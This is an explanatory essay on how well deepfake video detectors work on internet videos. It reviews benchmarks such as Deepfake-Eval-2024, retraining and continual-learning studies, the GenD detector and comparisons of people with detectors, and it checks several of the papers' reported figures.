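Detectors may work less well on some racial groups than on others. On faces from the YouTube deepfakes, CapsuleForensics had an average F1 score of 48% for Asian faces, 72% for white faces and 74% for Black faces. Pu and colleagues suspected racial bias but could not trace it to the training data, because their software for estimating race gave confident labels to too few of the FaceForensics++ faces. Researchers could directly measure the effect of having few people in the training data by training the same network on three sets of clips, showing 28, 100 and 486 people. They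 would keep the number of clips, forging methods and compression the same across the sets, and test all three versions on the same internet videos.

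## Has training on internet videos solved the problem since?

Training on internet videos has not yet solved the problem. In tests published in 2025, detectors trained on research videos did at least as badly on internet videos as Dessa's first detector had, and some did no better than guessing. Retraining on internet videos helps, but the retrained detectors still made many mistakes, and training on current deepfakes may do little to help detect future ones. The best reason for optimism is a detector that does well on many research datasets it wasn't trained on, even though its training included no internet deepfakes.

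### Deepfake-Eval-2024

TrueMedia.org was a non-profit website where people could check a suspicious video, image or recording for AI manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers used it from April 2024, and the general public from September. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test for detectors from files submitted to the site and posts that users of X (formerly Twitter) had flagged as possibly manipulated. In an earlier version of the paper, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) count 1,072 real videos and 964 fake ones, about 45 hours in total.

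These videos are closer to what a newsroom has to deal with than Pu and colleagues' openly labelled deepfakes, because somebody had doubts about each one. People had doubted even the real videos, which makes the test harder than sorting ordinary uploads. But the seven people who labelled the collection left out any video they couldn't classify as real or fake by tracing the original, consulting fact-checkers or looking for signs such as lips that didn't match the speech. They may therefore have excluded some of the most convincing fakes.

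The team ran three open-source video detectors without retraining them. Compared with the research videos that their developers had used, GenConViT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63, FTCN's from 0.87 to 0.50 and StyleFlow's from 0.95 to 0.51. The paper gives the average fall as 50%, but these figures don't produce that number. The mean AUC went from 0.93 to 0.55, and

(0.93 − 0.55) / 0.93 ≈ 0.41

which is a fall of 41%. The same formula reproduces the paper's figures for audio (48%) and images (45%), so the 50% is probably a mistake. Either percentage understates the damage, because an AUC of 0.5 is already guessing. The detectors' average lead over guessing shrank from 0.43 to 0.05, a loss of almost 90%. Even GenConViT, the best of them, missed half the fakes and flagged 31% of the real videos.

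Chandra and colleagues also tested the December 2024 versions of six commercial video detectors. The best classified 78% of the videos correctly. It missed 23% of the fakes, and 23% of the videos it flagged as fake were real. The companies' contracts barred the team from naming the company behind it.

The evidence that human analysts do better than detectors is weaker. The leader of the labelling team rechecked 243 videos that others had labelled and disagreed with 6.6% of the labels, and from this the team estimated that an analyst would be at least 90% accurate. But two people with the same training can make the same mistake, and nobody tested the analysts on videos whose origin was independently known. The analysts could also search the internet for the original footage, while the detectors had only the video file.

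### Two more tests on videos from the internet

In *SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested 16 detectors on 1,896 clips from Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. The developers had claimed that their detectors generalize. Most of the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. None had an AUC above 0.70, and XceptionNet's was 0.39. CSIRO (2025) announced that none of the 16 could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

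Some of the F1 scores in this test were above 0.84, which looks respectable. But 1,383 of the clips were fake and only 513 were real, so a program that called every clip fake would have scored

F1 = 2 × 1,383 / (2 × 1,383 + 513) ≈ 0.84

The same team also made 196 fakes from Google's actor videos, the collection that Metz says Dessa used. FTCN scored an average of 98.4% on these. One of the seven forging methods was DeepFaceLab, the program behind most of the YouTube deepfakes that Pu and colleagues collected. So unfamiliar software can't fully explain why FTCN does badly on internet videos. The footage, or what people and platforms do to it afterwards, must matter as well.

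Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, looked at politics. They took 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and suspected deepfakes that had circulated on social media since 2018. One model called every video fake and was right 81.5% of the time, so 141 of the videos must have been fake and 32 real. These are some of the results, from September 2025:

| Detector | Type | AUC | Accuracy | Fakes missed |
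|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-FDD | Academic | 0.737 | 80.6% | 4.6% |
| Hive Moderation | Commercial | 0.780 | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| AI or Not | Commercial | 0.594 | 75.1% | 17.0% |
| Incode | Commercial | 0.447 | 77.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | General AI model | 0.853 | 68.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General AI model | 0.800 | 74.0% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General AI model | 0.797 | 74.0% | 24.8% |

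PG-FDD had the best AUC of the academic detectors and missed few fakes, but its accuracy implies that it also called nearly all the real videos fake. Hive Moderation had the reverse problem. Lin and colleagues describe it as prone to calling real videos fake, but the reported figures are possible only if it missed 93 of the 141 fakes and wrongly flagged just three real videos. Its AUC was the best of the commercial tools, so a lower threshold would probably have helped a great deal. An ordinary user can't know that, because finding a better threshold requires a set of correctly labelled videos.

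GPT-5 ranked the videos best, although it wasn't built as a deepfake detector. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models such as GPT-5 benefit from looking things up online. If so, it may partly have been recognizing fakes that journalists had already exposed, which would help much less with new videos of people who aren't famous. The test included only 32 real videos, so small differences in AUC mean little. Later models may also do better.

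### How much does retraining on internet videos help?

Dessa's remedy was to add internet videos to the training data, and Chandra and colleagues tried something similar. They fine-tuned the three open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the other 40%:

| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | Fakes missed, before | Fakes missed, after | Real videos flagged, before | Real videos flagged, after |
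|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.63 | 0.82 | 50% | 35% | 31% | 17% |
| FTCN | 0.50 | 0.71 | 66% | 39% | 33% | 30% |
| StyleFlow | 0.51 | 0.56 | 56% | 34% | 39% | 61% |

GenConViT really did get better, with fewer mistakes of both kinds. StyleFlow mostly exchanged missed fakes for false alarms. On average the AUC rose by 27%. (The paper's figure of 57.6% does not follow from its tables.)

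This is good evidence that Dessa was right about the importance of training data. After fine-tuning, GenConViT was 75% accurate, close to the best commercial detector's 78%. Chandra and colleagues infer that the companies' advantage may come mainly from the videos they train on. But a detector that misses 35% of fakes is not much better than the one Dessa discarded.

Even these scores may be inflated. The paper mentions no attempt to separate the training and test videos by date or source, and the team apparently kept near-copies, such as two croppings of the same video. A test video would be easier to classify if the detector had trained on a near-copy of it.

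How much retraining helped also depended on the kind of fake. Some of the videos appeared to be entirely generated by programs such as OpenAI's Sora. GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on these than on other videos before fine-tuning, but only 5% less accurate afterwards. For videos in which only some of the faces were fake, the gap narrowed from 31% to 17%. For changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location, it grew from 17% to 35%, probably because accuracy rose on the other videos but not on these. Detectors that look for forgery in faces can't be expected to detect changes elsewhere. Le and colleagues found that more than 96% of the 51 detectors they reviewed mainly targeted face swaps or changed expressions.

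### Training on deepfakes in order of date

A detector retrained on internet videos from 2024 will have to deal with deepfakes from 2025. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) simulated this by introducing detectors to six datasets, released between 2018 and 2024, in order of release. In each simulated month, a detector trained on a few hundred new examples, mostly from the latest datasets. The team tried four small networks and eight training strategies in more than 600 runs. Several strategies aim to stop a network from forgetting old deepfakes as it learns new ones, for example by mixing some stored old examples in with the new ones.

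After each stage, the team measured how well the detector did on datasets that had not yet come out:

forward AUC(t) = (1/n) × Σ AUC(Cₜ, Dᵢ)

Cₜ is the detector at time t, and the sum runs over the n datasets Dᵢ released after t. A similar average over the datasets already released measures how well the detector still works on them.

The detectors remembered fairly well. The best averaged 0.915 on datasets already released, and updating them took about 155 times less computing than retraining from scratch. Their average scores on future datasets were between 0.47 and 0.57, whatever the network or strategy. In the best single case, a detector reached 0.594 on the next dataset in line. The team also estimated that with each further dataset a detector keeps only 54% of its lead over guessing, so that after k steps the best one could hope for is

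0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ

At k = 3, this is 0.515. One of the six datasets was WildDeepfake, so some of these detectors had trained on internet deepfakes and still failed on later ones.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that every forging program leaves its own signature and that no detector trained once and never updated can generalize. These conclusions go further than their experiment supports. The last two datasets, COCOFake and CIFAKE, consist of still images generated from scratch, and CIFAKE's are 32 pixels wide and mostly don't show people. A network trained on faces in videos would struggle with tiny pictures of other things even if the videos and pictures had come out in the same week. The networks were also small enough to run on a phone. Still, the result fits Thurairatnam's remark that the problem keeps changing.

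### A detector that generalizes without internet deepfakes

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, kept the old research videos but changed the detector. They began with large image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing it. One of them was CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text. These encoders have about 304 million adjustable numbers, and retraining all of those numbers on a small set of deepfakes makes the network overfit, meaning it gets better on the training videos and worse on others.

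Their detector, GenD, changes only about 0.03% of those numbers. They belong to the layer normalization steps, which keep the values inside a network within a steady range:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is a value passing through the network, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values alongside it. Training adjusts the parameters γ and β throughout the encoder, along with a small final layer that classifies the input as real or fake. Roughly, this strengthens the features that help identify fakes, weakens the rest, and leaves nearly everything the encoder had already learned unchanged.

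GenD then scales the encoder's output for each picture to a length of one, which places all the outputs on the surface of a sphere. During training, one penalty pulls together the outputs for pictures with the same label, and another spreads all the outputs out. These steps improved detection less than letting γ and β change. With CLIP, the average AUC on 14 unfamiliar datasets was 0.760 with a new final layer alone, 0.903 once γ and β could change, and 0.912 with the sphere and penalties added.

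The training set was FaceForensics++ from 2019. Celeb-DF++ is a much harder test than that dataset's own test set. Li and colleagues set 590 real videos against 53,196 fakes made with 22 methods. Eight of the methods swap faces, seven transfer one person's expressions to another, and seven make a face speak to match a recording. GenD had trained on only four methods, and none of them worked from sound. The table compares its three versions, each with a different encoder, with ForAda and Effort, two other recent detectors built on CLIP:

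| Detector | Celeb-DF (v2) | Celeb-DF++ | DeepSpeak v2 (2025) | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForAda | 0.957 | 0.756 | 0.728 | 0.884 |
| Effort | 0.932 | 0.787 | 0.644 | 0.885 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 0.946 | 0.859 | 0.777 | 0.912 |
| GenD (PE) | 0.950 | 0.895 | 0.786 | 0.914 |
| GenD (DINO) | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.794 | 0.916 |

With the same training data, XceptionNet had scored only 0.387 on the first version of Celeb-DF. So detectors have become far better at handling unfamiliar forging methods, and Fontana and colleagues' claim that training once can never be enough looks too strong. However, while developing GenD, the team checked its progress on other videos from Celeb-DF++, DeepSpeak and one more of the 14 datasets. The team did not train GenD on these videos, but they may have influenced the choice of settings.

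It is unknown whether GenD would do as well on internet videos, because researchers made the fakes in all 14 datasets, and Deepfake-Eval-2024 isn't among them. Other detectors' results are discouraging. FTCN had an AUC of 0.87 on Celeb-DF but 0.50 on Deepfake-Eval-2024. A newer detector, described in *Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (2025), scored 0.924 on Celeb-DF but 0.742 on a set labelled "DFW", which is probably WildDeepfake. GenD also needs a clearly visible face, which internet videos don't always have.

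In another experiment, Yermakov and colleagues built 20 training sets in which every fake came with the real video it was made from, and 20 of the same size in which none did. Detectors trained on the unmatched sets overfitted sooner and did worse on other datasets. In a matched pair, the person and the room are the same in both videos, so the network has to learn to detect the forgery itself. This is a problem for Dessa's remedy, because someone who downloads deepfakes from the internet usually doesn't have the originals to pair them with.

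In the other experiment, they trained one detector on FaceForensics++, from 2019, and another on DeepSpeak v2, from 2025. The DeepSpeak detector did well on its own dataset but poorly on several older ones. The FaceForensics++ detector held up on most of the datasets, including many recent ones. New deepfakes are therefore useful to add to a varied collection of old ones, but they are a poor replacement for it.

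### People compared with detectors

In early 2025 a US judge asked a group at Northwestern University to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. The camera moved and zoomed, and his face was often small or partly hidden. The detectors the group tried failed to classify the fakes correctly. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) followed up by comparing 200 people with 95 detectors in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*.

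They used two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One came from DF40, a research dataset based on YouTube videos in which the faces are mostly front-on and easy to see. For the other, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the team swapped their faces with publicly available tools. Each participant judged 60 videos from one of the sets. The detectors were 32 designs, each trained separately on FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and DF40, less one that didn't work. The table gives their accuracy:

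| | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Unlike the participants in the FaceForensics++ study, who saw only stills, these people judged videos. They beat the average detector on both sets, and on the home videos the average detector was barely better than chance. People tended to accept fakes as real, while detectors tended to call real videos fake, so combining their judgments worked very well on DF40. On CharadesDF, adding the detectors did not improve accuracy, but it eliminated the 1% of cases in which the people as a group were confidently wrong.

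The combined human score required about six judges per video. Postiglione and colleagues also gave more weight to judges who had done well on the other videos, which requires already knowing which of those videos are fake. The average detector score is also easy to beat, since it includes old and weak designs. All 95 detectors had trained only on research datasets, like Dessa's first detector. The team did not test a detector retrained on home videos like those in the study, which would have been closer to Dessa's second.
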